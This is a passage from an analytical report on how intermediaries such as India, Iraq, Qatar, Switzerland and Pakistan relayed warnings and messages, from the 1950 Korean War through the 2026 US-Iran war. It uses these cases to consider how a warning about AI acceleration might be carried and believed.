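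Zhou had also warned the world directly, in a speech in Beijing. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported him as saying that China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour". China's chief of staff had made similar threats the week before. CIA's *Report of Indications of Soviet-Communist Intentions* (1950) records that on 4 October an American interagency intelligence committee listed recent Chinese statements alongside new evidence of deployments to Manchuria.

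Most of the written reasons for disbelief concerned China itself. The CIA and many State Department officials thought that Moscow controlled Beijing's foreign policy, and the Soviet Union was plainly staying out of the fighting. They also assumed that Chinese leaders weighed the odds as they did. Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene, because it had just come out of a civil war and had barely begun to build an air force. He and Truman also believed Beijing understood that the United States had no designs on China. They had said so repeatedly in public, but Beijing did not believe them. Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in June, and American aircraft had since attacked places in Manchuria, apparently by accident.

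Truman had also made his choice by 27 September, five days before Zhou saw Panikkar, when he authorized MacArthur to cross the 38th parallel. The order applied only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or was expected to, so the warning could have stopped the advance if Washington had believed it. But some officials wanted to go on even if the danger was real. *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* (Henderson, 1950) reports that on 6 October the American ambassador in Delhi told a senior Indian official that hesitation in the face of Chinese threats might encourage intervention. Three days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to keep fighting if Chinese troops appeared, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success.

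Distrust of Panikkar therefore looks like a minor cause of the failure. It gave sceptics an easy argument and may have influenced people who were undecided. But most officials seem to have accepted that Zhou had made the threat and doubted only that he would carry it out, a question no ambassador could have settled, however trusted.

Beijing had not yet decided whether to intervene either. According to the account of the debate at commonprogram.science (1950), a collection of Chinese documents, Liu Shaoqi, one of the most senior leaders, opposed intervention on 4 October. Peng Dehuai, who later commanded the Chinese forces in Korea, accepted Mao's view only after a sleepless night. On 13 October, in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (Mao, 1950), Mao reported that the Politburo now agreed to send troops even without Soviet air support. When Zhou spoke to Panikkar, he was describing a decision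 that his colleagues had yet to make. Even an honest, well-informed messenger in Beijing could have reported only that Mao wanted to fight and that others were reluctant.

On 12 October 1950, the CIA's *ORE 58-50* called full-scale Chinese intervention "not probable in 1950", barring a Soviet decision for global war. MacArthur told Truman on the 15th that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu River, and that they would be "slaughtered". Chinese divisions had probably begun crossing the day before, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. Even after direct contact with these troops, Davies's draft memorandum of 7 November, *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), still considered the possibility that the intervention was "essentially a bluff". China launched a massive offensive on 25 November and drove the UN forces into retreat.

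Zhou's later warnings were taken a little more seriously. In February 1951, Penfield reported from London that British officials suspected Zhou's latest message through India was propaganda, but worried that he might mean it this time too. Panikkar remained a doubtful source. In June 1952, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) passed on an account of another of his talks with Zhou, but cautioned that it rested entirely on Panikkar's recollection. The caution was reasonable, since the two versions of the 1950 conversation differed.

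### Iran's notices of its own strikes

Iran has used third countries to warn of its own imminent attacks. In January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qasem Soleimani, a senior commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Early on 8 January, Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The office of Iraq's prime minister, Adel Abdul Mahdi, said he had received an official verbal message from Iran. According to Courthouse News, Iran said its response "had begun or would begin shortly" and would hit only places where US forces were stationed, but did not name them.

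The message arrived shortly after midnight, and Cho's *Iran Informed Iraqi Prime Minister Just Before 'US Base Attack'* mentions a gap of about an hour before the attack. Abdul Mahdi's office said an American call came at the same time as the message, while missiles were already falling, so Iraq probably had an hour at most. Accounts differ on whom he warned. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, his office said only that it had warned Iraqi commanders. The New Arab's *Iraq, Finland received 'advance warning' of Iran missile attack on US forces* (2020) says he also warned American troops at the base. Washington and Tehran were also exchanging messages through Switzerland that month, so Iraq was not the only possible route.

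Accounts of the notice Iran gave in April 2024 conflict. On 13 April Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel, after a suspected Israeli strike on the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, said the next day that Iran had given neighbouring countries and the United States 72 hours' notice. Mason, Rasheed and Nakhoul (2024), in *Iran says it gave warning before attacking Israel*, found that Turkish, Jordanian and Iraqi officials supported his account, at least on notice to the region. American officials said that Iran had not warned the United States.

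The two sides may have been talking about different things. Turkey's foreign ministry said it had carried messages between Washington and Tehran to keep reactions proportionate, according to Premium Times' *We gave warning before attacking Israel*. A Turkish diplomatic source described the Iranian message as a promise to answer the embassy attack and go no further, and said that what followed was no surprise. Such a message stated Iran's aims but would not have told anyone what to evacuate. The American official who denied the claim complained that Iran had not given "any sense of ... these will be the targets, so evacuate them", according to Shafaq News' *Iran did not inform its neighbors of the attack on Israel* (2024).

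Both governments also had reasons to shape their accounts. Iran wanted to look restrained, and Washington did not want to appear to have known about an attack on Israel and let it happen. The same official said Iran had intended a high level of destruction, which is hard to reconcile with a courtesy warning. Israel and its partners shot down most of the drones and missiles before they reached Israeli territory. Washington probably knew an attack was coming, but there is no public evidence that it received a target list or the time of the attack through any third country.

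The clearest case came on 23 June 2025, when Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. The United States had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that weekend. According to Shafaq News' *US media* (2025), three Iranian officials told the New York Times that Iran had coordinated the strike with Qatari officials beforehand to reduce casualties. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Qatar closed its airspace and the American embassy told US citizens to take shelter hours before the attack. No one was hurt, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) called the strike "largely symbolic".

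President Trump publicly thanked Iran for "early notice", which he said had made it possible for nobody to be killed or injured. CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base* noted that he did not explain how long the notice was or who delivered it. He gave a different account at a rally in Iowa on 3 July, saying that Iran had called him, asked to take fourteen shots and given the exact time (TRT World, 2025). If the call took place, the intermediary was less important than it appears. The Iranian officials' account is more specific about Qatar and fits what Qatar did that day, but the officials were anonymous.

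| Warning | Carrier | Notice | How specific | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's threat to fight in Korea, October 1950 | India, partly through Britain | About 11 days before Chinese troops began crossing | Clear trigger; no date or size of force | Washington discounted it and crossed the parallel |
| Iran's strike on bases in Iraq, January 2020 | Iraq | About an hour at most | American positions in Iraq; no bases named | Iraq alerted its commanders; accounts differ on whether it alerted US troops |
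| Iran's attack on Israel, April 2024 | Turkey and other neighbouring states | 72 hours by Iran's account; Washington denied it | Limited retaliation; no public sign of targets or a time | Governments expected an attack; no known precaution depended on the notice |
| Iran's strike on Al Udeid, June 2025 | Qatar, by Iranian officials' account | Apparently hours | Probably the base; exact time only by Trump's account | Qatar closed its airspace, and Americans took shelter |

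The comparison with India is also limited because Iran was about to fire missiles into Iraq and Qatar, so it had its own reasons to tell them. They were recipients of the warning as well as intermediaries, and could act on it whether or not Washington believed it. The Americans also had other information. Fox News cited military sources who said that US forces at Al Udeid had anticipated the strike and were already on alert. Qatar's notice may have mattered more for showing that Iran meant to keep the attack small than for telling the Americans it was coming.

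### Why a checkable warning is easier to credit

Iran's notices could be checked. If a government announces an attack for tonight, everyone will know by morning whether it told the truth, and satellites may detect the preparations sooner. A false alarm would make the next notice less useful to the sender. Giving notice also meant that Iran gave up surprise. A government that wanted to kill as many soldiers as possible would have little reason to warn them, although it might send a false warning to mislead them about the target.

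Zhou's threat was conditional on an American action. A government may be tempted to make such a threat even as a bluff, because if the other side backs down, the threat has worked and nobody finds out whether it was real. If the other side goes ahead, it learns the truth too late. The receiver can look for troops near the border, as American intelligence did, but troops may be there to make a bluff convincing. The American consul general in Hong Kong thought this was why some of the reported Chinese units were in Manchuria.

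Whether a government should act on a warning depends on the burden of taking precautions as well as on how likely the warning is to be true. Suppose a government believes with probability *p* that the event will happen, that being unprepared would cause a loss of *L*, and that precautions would prevent the whole loss but impose a burden of *C*. It should take precautions when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the burden of sheltering is 1 and the loss from an unprotected strike is 100, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough. The fact that people sheltered at Al Udeid is therefore weak evidence that anyone fully believed Iran.

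In Korea, by contrast, *C* was very large, because heeding Zhou would have meant giving up on unifying the country. *L* looked small, because MacArthur expected to destroy any Chinese force that crossed the Yalu. If *C* is larger than *L*, the recipient has no reason to stop even when it is certain the warning is true. The Joint Chiefs came close to this position when they told MacArthur to continue against Chinese troops if he thought he could win. Judging these warnings only by whether the recipient changed course is therefore misleading, because Washington could have taken Zhou more seriously and still crossed the 38th parallel.

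An AI acceleration warning falls between the two. The sender makes no threat, so the message is less suspect than Zhou's. Part of it describes the present, such as how much research AI systems already do, which outsiders could check if they could see inside the laboratories. The forecast is harder to check because it would take months, not hours, to come true or fail. Beijing would also wonder what Washington wanted in return. If the warning came with a request for restraint, it would look much like the 1950 warning, with a rival describing a danger that only Chinese concessions could avert.

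Washington could move the message closer to Iran's end by including predictions that Beijing could soon test. For example, it might predict that a particular American company will release a model by March that can complete a specified research task unaided. If the model appeared on time, the next message would deserve more trust. But a correct prediction about one model would not prove that progress was about to speed up sharply, and the most important systems might never be released. The size of the request also matters. Beijing could send a few experts to examine evidence with little effort and only slight belief in the warning, but it would need to believe the warning much more strongly to slow its own AI programme.

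Korea also suggests that whether a warning is believed depends heavily on what the receiver already thinks. Chinese officials at the 2024 talks in Switzerland treated runaway AI as almost theoretical, much as Acheson treated a Chinese attack as irrational. A more trusted messenger would not have been enough to change either view. Beijing may be more receptive since Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026, but that alarm was about cyberattacks and does not show that Chinese leaders now expect AI research to accelerate itself.

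### Which warnings leave a record

Readers cannot infer a success rate from these four cases. Historians know the 1950 warning in detail because the war that followed was a disaster for Washington and the American files are now open. If Truman had stopped at the parallel, people would probably still be arguing about whether Zhou was bluffing. A warning that frightens a government into changing course may later look like an empty threat. When a warning concerns an attack that never comes, neither side has much reason to mention it again.

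Iran's notices, by contrast, are known because someone wanted credit for them. Amirabdollahian announced his 72 hours' notice to show that Iran had behaved responsibly, and Trump used Iran's notice to present its retaliation as weak and finished. Most of the evidence comes from officials speaking within a day or two of the attacks, often anonymously, whereas Ovodenko could compare memos that their writers had expected to keep secret. Any warning carried by a third country is missing from the comparison if both governments still want to hide it.

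## Swiss and Pakistani channels between the United States and Iran

The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in April 1980, and the two governments have since relied heavily on other countries to carry messages. Switzerland represents the United States in Tehran as its protecting power. Pakistan shares a long border with Iran, and its army chief is on unusually good terms with President Trump. Both countries were available as intermediaries when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, so the war allows a comparison of a neutral messenger with a political friend.

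### What a protecting power can do

The modern rules on protecting powers are in Articles 45 and 46 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Under Article 45, a state that breaks off relations or recalls its mission may entrust its embassy building, archives, interests and citizens to a third state "acceptable to the receiving State". Article 46 lets a state temporarily protect the interests of another that has no mission in the country, with the host's prior consent. For the mandate in Tehran, Washington had to ask and both Bern and Iran had to agree, and any of the three could end it.

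Neither article mentions political messages, but protecting powers have carried them in practice. Much of their work is more ordinary. Roland Büchel, a Swiss member of parliament, argued in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) that people overrate the mandate and that it mostly means consular services such as visas. Switzerland has also helped with prisoner exchanges, including one in 2020, according to Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026).

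The United States gives its message to Swiss officials in Washington or Bern. The Swiss foreign ministry sends it over an encrypted government network to its embassy in Tehran, and the ambassador delivers it by hand to the Iranian foreign ministry. Iranian replies return the same way.

Pakistan likewise serves as Iran's protecting power in the United States, and its embassy in Washington has housed the Iranian interests section since 1992. Accounts of the 2026 war, however, attribute Pakistan's influence to its political and personal ties and hardly mention this mandate.

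### The fax of May 2003

On 4 May 2003, a few weeks after American troops captured Baghdad, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed the State Department a short, unsigned plan for settling relations between the United States and Iran. Under the plan, Iran would open its nuclear programme to full scrutiny, act against al-Qaeda members on its territory, stop arming Palestinian groups and press Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it supports, to become a purely political organization. The United States would lift sanctions, stop trying to change Iran's political system and accept its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

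Guldimann wrote in a covering letter that he had discussed the plan with Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador in Paris and a nephew of the foreign minister. Kharrazi had told him that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, agreed with 85 to 90 percent of it. Washington therefore had only Guldimann's report of what Kharrazi said Khamenei thought, and could not tell which parts of the plan Khamenei disagreed with.

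The Bush administration did not reply to Iran and complained to the Swiss that Guldimann had exceeded his role. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said officials could not tell which parts of the offer came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. He added that it did not match what American diplomats were hearing from Iranians in person. Other former officials, including Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East at the White House, believed the offer was serious and that the administration had wasted it.

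The doubts were reasonable, but they also suited an administration that had just won a quick victory in Iraq and saw little need to bargain with Iran. If the administration had wanted to know whether the plan was genuine, it could have asked the Iranian officials whom American officials were quietly meeting in Geneva that spring.

The receiver of a relayed message needs to know whether anyone changed it on the way, who wrote it, and whether the writer had the authority to make the offer. Encryption protects the message in transit, but it does not prove who wrote it before it entered the system or whether the writer spoke for the leadership. Authority was the main difficulty in 2003, because Khamenei, not an ambassador in Paris, made the final decisions on relations with the United States. Guldimann had tried to settle the question of authority by describing the plan's origins, but his explanation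 only made officials in Washington wonder how much of the plan was his own.

### The messages of January 2020

Within hours of killing Qasem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, the United States sent Iran an encrypted fax through the Swiss, urging it not to escalate. Officials described the exchange to The Wall Street Journal the following week. The fax arrived in a sealed room at the Swiss embassy in Tehran, on a special machine that only senior staff with key cards could use. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, took it to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, that morning. Zarif responded angrily and called the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, a bully. More messages followed over the next few days, and officials on both sides described them as much calmer than their leaders' public statements.

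After firing missiles at the bases in Iraq on 8 January, Iran told Washington through the Swiss and others that its retaliation was over. The missiles killed nobody, and Trump decided not to strike back. The US military later diagnosed more than a hundred troops with brain injuries.

These messages clearly came from the American government, which sent its own words over an established line. Leitner, the ambassador, added no proposals of his own and handed the messages to a minister who answered on the spot. The line did not guarantee secrecy, and a Revolutionary Guards commander soon said on Iranian television that Washington had asked Iran to keep its revenge in proportion.

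It is harder to say whether the messages prevented a war. Iran was much weaker than the United States, so it already had reason to keep its response small. The Swiss may have made each government more confident that the other wanted to stop, but both could also see that from Iran's limited strike and Trump's decision not to retaliate.

### An embassy closes but the line stays open

In February 2026, shortly before the war, Switzerland hosted two rounds of talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Oman mediated, but the two sides reached no agreement. The American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February killed Khamenei, and Switzerland offered its good offices the same day.

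On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) told Reuters that its channel was still active and worked in both directions (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*). Four Swiss staff left Tehran the next day. On 11 March the ambassador, Olivier Bangerter, and the five others who remained drove out of Iran. The ministry announced that it had temporarily closed the embassy but would keep the channel open. According to FDFA (2026), Switzerland could exercise its mandate from anywhere.

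After Bern consulted both governments, a team of four returned to Tehran in the week of 24 April to prepare the embassy's gradual reopening. They could not yet offer consular services. The Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026) says the line stayed open throughout, but does not explain who delivered messages in Tehran during those six weeks. The Swiss may have handed them to Iran's embassy in Bern instead.

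These statements show that the channel was available, but not how much either side used it. Daniel Moeckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that outsiders could not know this. He described the Swiss channel as one of many between the two countries and thought it might have lost some of its momentum.

### Pakistan takes over the messages

Pakistan's role became public in late March. Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief and the most powerful man in the country, discussed the war with Trump by phone on 22 March. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif spoke to Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, the next day and then offered to host direct talks in Islamabad, according to DW's *US-Iran deal* (2026).

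On 26 March Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed that his country was relaying messages between the United States and Iran. Washington had sent 15 points, which Iran was considering. Türkiye and Egypt were also helping. Dar called the exchange "indirect talks". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had rejected that description on state television the day before, calling the contact "simply an exchange of messages through our friends", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan relaying messages in US-Iran indirect talks* (2026).

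The two men were describing the same exchange of messages. Araghchi's wording let Iran study an American proposal while still under attack without admitting that it was negotiating, and made it easier to deny Trump's claim that Tehran was eager for a deal. But seventeen days after the interview, the speaker of Iran's parliament was negotiating with the American vice-president in Islamabad.

By then Pakistan had helped to arrange a ceasefire. Trump had threatened to destroy "a whole civilization" unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, by 8 p.m. on 7 April. That afternoon Sharif asked him on X to extend the deadline by two weeks, and asked Iran to open the strait as a gesture of goodwill. Trump agreed to suspend the bombing for two weeks, citing his conversations with Sharif, according to IANS's *'Draft - Pakistan's PM Message on X'*. He made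 the ceasefire conditional on Iran opening the strait completely and immediately, ABC News (2026) reported. It was already 8 April in Iran and Pakistan when Trump agreed.

Sharif's post first appeared with the heading "Draft - Pakistan's PM Message on X", which his staff quickly removed. Ryan Grim, an American journalist quoted by NDTV (2026), argued that Sharif's own office would not call him "Pakistan's PM" and that the Americans or Israelis must have written the post. An unnamed Pakistani official replied that his office routinely used such labels and that someone had published a draft by mistake. According to The News' *Propaganda being spread about PM's tweet* (2026), the same official claimed that Hossein Amir-Abdollahian had then answered positively for Iran, but Amir-Abdollahian had died in a helicopter crash in May 2024. Either the official or the newspaper got a basic fact wrong,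 which makes the rest of the denial less convincing.

The New York Times made a narrower claim than Grim. According to the extract in Political Wire (2026), a person briefed on the exchange said that the White House had seen and approved the post before Sharif published it, which does not mean that the White House wrote it. But if the report is right, Trump knew about the appeal beforehand and could present his retreat as a favour to a friend. Kissinger had used Yahya Khan in much the same way in 1971, with the same risk to the intermediary's credibility if the arrangement was discovered.

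In a second announcement, Sharif wrote that the two countries and their allies had agreed to a ceasefire "everywhere including Lebanon" (LatestLY, 2026). Israeli strikes across Lebanon then killed at least 200 people, and the ceasefire nearly collapsed within a day, according to *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran* by Pager, Rogers and Fassihi. The public had only Sharif's post to go by, and could not tell whether Israel had broken a term it had accepted or Sharif had announced a term Israel had not accepted. A signed text that both sides had seen would have settled the question.

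### From Islamabad to Bürgenstock

On 11 April, Vice President JD Vance and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, led their delegations in a long session in Islamabad. Chatham House's *What does Pakistan gain from its Iran–US diplomacy?* (2026) called this the first direct high-level contact between the two countries since 1979, but Secretary of State John Kerry, whom Vance outranked, met Zarif many times during the nuclear negotiations of 2013 to 2015. Munir took part in three-way discussions, which led Michael Kugelman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, to tell DW that Pakistan was mediating directly rather than just passing messages.

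The session did not end the war. Trump extended the ceasefire at Pakistan's request later in April, according to Reuters' *Pakistan PM welcomes US-Iran ceasefire extension* (2026). Munir went to Tehran on 22 May, joined by a Qatari delegation, to try to finish a letter of intent that would end the fighting and allow another 30 days to negotiate a broader agreement. An American official told Axios that drafts were going back and forth every day without much progress, and called the process "agonizing" (*Pakistani field marshal in Tehran to try to seal U.S.-Iran deal*). Ordoñez (2026) reported for NPR that in June the two sides were increasingly striking each other despite the ceasefire.

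Sharif announced a deal in mid-June, with a signing planned in Switzerland on the 19th, according to Arab News' *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?* (2026). The document, known as the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, had 14 points. It provided for an end to hostilities, the reopening of the strait and negotiations on a permanent settlement, according to Arab News' *Pakistan PM to visit Tehran on Friday amid US-Iran mediation efforts* (2026). The two sides were to discuss Iran's nuclear programme over 60 days.

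Talks on carrying out the memorandum took place at Bürgenstock, a mountain resort in central Switzerland, after a postponement. The Swiss foreign ministry said it was providing a "discreet and reliable setting" and refused to say who was there or what they were discussing, according to Xinhua's *Switzerland says continues to provide discreet, reliable setting for U.S.-Iran talks* (2026). Switzerland hosted the talks as a neutral state, while Pakistan and Qatar, as politically friendly states, attended as mediators and worked on the text.

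AP's *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026) says the memorandum collapsed within days, whereas Arab News' *Pakistan PM in Tehran for ECO summit as US-Iran conflict persists* says it collapsed within weeks. The dates of the fighting fit Arab News' account better. According to Sputnik's Arabic service (2026), a Russian state outlet, the US military attacked Iran repeatedly from 8 to 23 July, so the first of these strikes came 19 days after the planned signing. Disputes over the strait may well have begun within days, though. Washington said it was responding to Iranian attacks on merchant ships, while Tehran accused Washington of violating the memorandum.

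### A shorter timetable, but the same dispute

In late July, after encouragement from China, Pakistan looked for a way to restart the talks. By then, attacks on Saudi Arabia by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, had made Pakistan's position harder, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan explores renewed US-Iran talks path* (2026). Pakistan has a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia. Munir returned to Tehran on 24 August and met senior political and security officials. Iran's presidential office promised that the visit's results would become clear later.

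In September, Iran sent Washington a new plan through Qatar. The strait would reopen within a week if the United States lifted its naval blockade of Iranian ports, released frozen Iranian money and waived sanctions on Iranian oil, among other conditions. Trump at first said he had rejected it. Mediators kept working on a draft that linked the reopening to a separate arrangement between Iran and Oman for managing shipping without the tolls Iran had wanted to charge. An American official told AP that the sides were far apart on timing and on who should move first.

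The mediators later suggested cutting the timetable from seven days to two, according to Standart, a Bulgarian newspaper citing the Iranian news agency Tasnim. In an interview published on 20 November, Araghchi said the United States would meet its commitments on the first day, and Iran could open the strait and start negotiations on the second. He said even two hours might be enough if Washington accepted Iran's conditions. The shorter plan still required the United States to act first, which the American official had objected to in September.

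Dar said on 16 November that Washington had not yet answered and that he hoped it would now that the American midterm elections were over, according to Report's *Pakistan continues diplomatic efforts to resolve US–Iran conflict* (2026). Later that month, Iran's ambassador in Islamabad said his government was still exchanging messages with Washington through Qatar and Pakistan, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. On 1 December, a Qatari official spoke of continuing communications after a months-long impasse, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The American blockade was still in force, and US forces were escorting ships through the strait. On 4 December, Sharif met Pezeshkian in Tehran and offered to host new talks, according to Abbasi's *Pakistan offers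 to host fresh US-Iran peace talks in Islamabad* (2026).

| Intermediary | Connection to the two sides | Work in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Protecting power for the United States in Iran | Kept a line open; hosted talks in Geneva and at Bürgenstock | No means of pressing either side |
| Pakistan | Borders Iran; close to Trump | Relayed the 15 points; sought the ceasefire; hosted the April talks; mediated the June memorandum | Wants American investment and depends on Gulf money |
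| Qatar | Hosts the largest US base in the region; experienced go-between with Iran | Joined the mediation by May; carried Iran's September plan | Refused to mediate early in the war, while Iran was attacking it |
| Oman | Lies across the strait from Iran | Mediated in Geneva in February; negotiated shipping arrangements with Iran | Its shipping plan does not settle the wider dispute |
| Türkiye and Egypt | Regional states in contact with both sides | Supported Pakistan's relay in March | Supporting role only |

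Egypt was still coordinating with Pakistan in November through a group that also includes Türkiye and Saudi Arabia. Libnanews' *Iran–US*, a comparison of the mediators' official statements, found no statement that gave Egypt the same role as Pakistan or Qatar. With this many states involved, it is hard to tell how much any one contributed.

### Why Pakistan overtook Switzerland

Pakistan could reach the people who made the decisions. Trump had given Munir a private lunch at the White House in June 2025 and called him his "favorite field marshal". Vance said he had spoken to Munir more than to anyone else over several months. Munir's meetings in Iran in August included one with Mohsen Rezaei, the supreme leader's representative on the national security council, according to Asia Times (2026). A Swiss ambassador normally delivers a message to the foreign ministry, which does not control Iran's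 armed forces. In 2003, no one could be sure the message had Khamenei's approval. An intermediary who can talk to the security establishment has a better chance of finding out whether a message has such approval.

Pakistani officials also identified possible compromises and coordinated drafts, a senior diplomatic source in Islamabad told DW. The source had an obvious interest in praising Pakistan, but Elizabeth Threlkeld of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, agreed that Pakistan had helped find wording both sides could accept. Suggesting ideas can cause serious trouble for a protecting power, as Guldimann's experience shows. The United States had asked Switzerland to represent it, and complained when it suspected the ambassador of contributing ideas.

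China's support gave Pakistan's proposals more weight because Iran sells much of its oil to China and could not easily ignore China's backing. Kugelman thought China formally backed the Pakistani effort during Dar's visit to Beijing, which produced a joint call for peace. However, Farwa Aamer of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DW that China had played no overt part, but that Pakistan had kept it informed throughout.

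Switzerland's influence had been shrinking before the war. It was the protecting power for both Iran and Saudi Arabia after they broke off relations, but it had no part in the process that restored their ties in 2023, which China mediated with help from Oman and Iraq. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told Swissinfo that Switzerland's decision to join European sanctions on Russia in 2022 may have made Iran fear that its money could be frozen there. In the autumn of 2026, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland could help talks begin but lacked the political and military power to force a compromise, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss maintain efforts to find global peace*.

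Some of the apparent shift from Switzerland to Pakistan may only reflect differences in what each country makes public. Sharif and Dar announced their work on social media, while the Swiss foreign ministry would not say who was at Bürgenstock. Washington could have sent dozens of messages through Bern during the war without the public knowing. Pakistan led the public negotiations, but it is uncertain which country carried more of the private warnings.

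### What Switzerland still did better

Switzerland was ready to carry messages on the first day of the war. Pakistan's relay became public almost four weeks later, after its leaders had spent some time making phone calls. A standing mandate spares both sides from choosing and testing a messenger during a war. If the Swiss account is correct, the closure of the embassy did not interrupt the Swiss channel, because the agreement to carry messages does not require an open embassy.

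The Swiss were also further from the fighting. Qatar's foreign minister told Al Jazeera that his country would not mediate while Iran was attacking it. Iran also fired on Oman and Saudi Arabia. It did not attack Pakistan, but Pakistan had promised to help defend Saudi Arabia, so the Houthi attacks on the kingdom in July tested its neutrality. Switzerland had no such commitment, and it offered its good offices again in early August, when Pakistan's mediation had stalled.

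But Switzerland's neutrality has also drawn political criticism at home. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, told Swissinfo that the mandate had made her government soft on Iran and was the reason it had not adopted certain European sanctions. She was accusing Switzerland of a milder version of Nixon's silence over East Pakistan, but with the intermediary itself holding back to protect its role. Gerhard Pfister, another member of parliament, said that the good offices were a disservice to the Iranian people. Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, a member of Pfister's party, disagreed and wanted Switzerland to use the mandate to help end the war.

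The Swiss channel works well for simple messages such as those of January 2020 because the sender knows the route, the carrier has no proposal of its own to insert, and the receiver can treat the text as official. A sender who only wanted to deliver a warning about AI privately and accurately might need such a channel. But the Swiss had no particular power to make Zarif believe Pompeo, and the record contains no evidence that they tried.

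### Doubts about Pakistan's independence

Critics question whether Pakistan was mediating for both sides or mainly working for Trump, whom it had courted for months. "We read him right," a former Pakistani senator told the Washington Post. Pakistan nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize in June 2025, joined his Board of Peace for Gaza and agreed to develop its oil reserves with American help, according to *How Pakistan Became the Iran War's Unlikely Peace Negotiator* (Kurlantzick, 2026).

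Some of the deals involved people close to the negotiations. In January 2026 Pakistan signed an agreement on digital payments with an affiliate of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's family backs. Zach Witkoff, who co-founded the firm, is the son of Steve Witkoff, who negotiated with Iran for Trump. In September 2025 an American company had also signed a $500 million memorandum with Pakistani army organizations to mine critical minerals. These agreements suggest how Pakistan gained its access to Trump, and they gave its leaders a reason not to displease him. They cannot have been a reward for mediating in the war, because they came before it.

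Pakistan had an equally strong reason to want the war over. It imports more than 85 percent of its oil, mostly from the Gulf, and the shortage forced the government to close schools and put public employees on a four-day week. It shares a 900-kilometre border with Iran and has one of the world's largest Shia populations, some of whom rioted after the killing of Khamenei. On 17 April, nine days after the ceasefire, Saudi Arabia gave Pakistan another $3 billion in support and extended a $5 billion facility for three years. This left Pakistan more dependent on Saudi Arabia, which Iran was attacking. Chatham House does not present the money as payment for mediating, and Pakistan was close to bankruptcy anyway.

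In August, Reuters reported that before Munir traveled to Tehran, Trump had telephoned him and asked Pakistan to press Iran to return to the talks. Pakistan's foreign office denied that Munir was Trump's envoy. Saima Afzal, a researcher, defended him in Asia Times, writing that Pakistan carried proposals in both directions and added its own assessments, and that passing on one side's requests is a normal part of mediation. She cited unnamed diplomats in Washington and was arguing for Pakistan's role, so her article is not an independent check on it.

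Iran's behaviour is better evidence. It had every reason to notice if Pakistan was slanting messages in Washington's favour, yet it was still using Pakistan in November. That shows Iran found the channel useful, but not that it believed Pakistan was impartial. Iran also sent its September plan through Qatar. It may have done so to prevent either intermediary from distorting the exchange without the other noticing, or it could have chosen whoever was in New York that week.

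Pakistan may also not get the reward it hopes for. Chatham House notes that after Yahya's service in 1971, Pakistani leaders expected the United States to help hold the country together, but East Pakistan became independent anyway.

### What unnamed officials can establish

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 messages comes from officials who spoke anonymously during the negotiations. These officials are most reliable on simple facts that several people could contradict. In September, three regional and two American officials told AP that the indirect talks were continuing after Trump said he rejected Iran's plan. They worked for different governments and gained different things from the story, so they are unlikely to have all invented it.

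A claim from a single source is weaker, even when many outlets repeat it. Political Wire and ThePrint both reported that the White House had approved Sharif's post, but both were repeating The New York Times, which relied on one person. Republishing can also introduce mistakes. The Korea Times ran AP's September article under a summary that wrongly placed the mediators in Cairo, apparently because AP's reporter had filed the story from there.

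Forecasts from people inside the talks did particularly badly. On 5 August an unnamed Pakistani source said efforts to reopen the strait were at an advanced stage (AlTaher, 2026, *New proposal being drafted as US and Iran seek Hormuz breakthrough*). Four months later the two sides were still deadlocked over it. The source may have believed this, since mediators see drafts improving and may mistake that for agreement. Mediators also have an interest in sounding hopeful, because pessimism can give either side a reason to leave.

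Anonymous reporting is least reliable on whether an intermediary changed anyone's mind. Trump credited Sharif and Munir with persuading him to stop the bombing in April, but The New York Times reported that he had approved Sharif's request before Sharif posted it, and he may already have wanted a way to stop. Historians would need the messages Washington and Tehran exchanged before the post to find out, and neither government has released them.

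## International bodies that receive and pass on warnings

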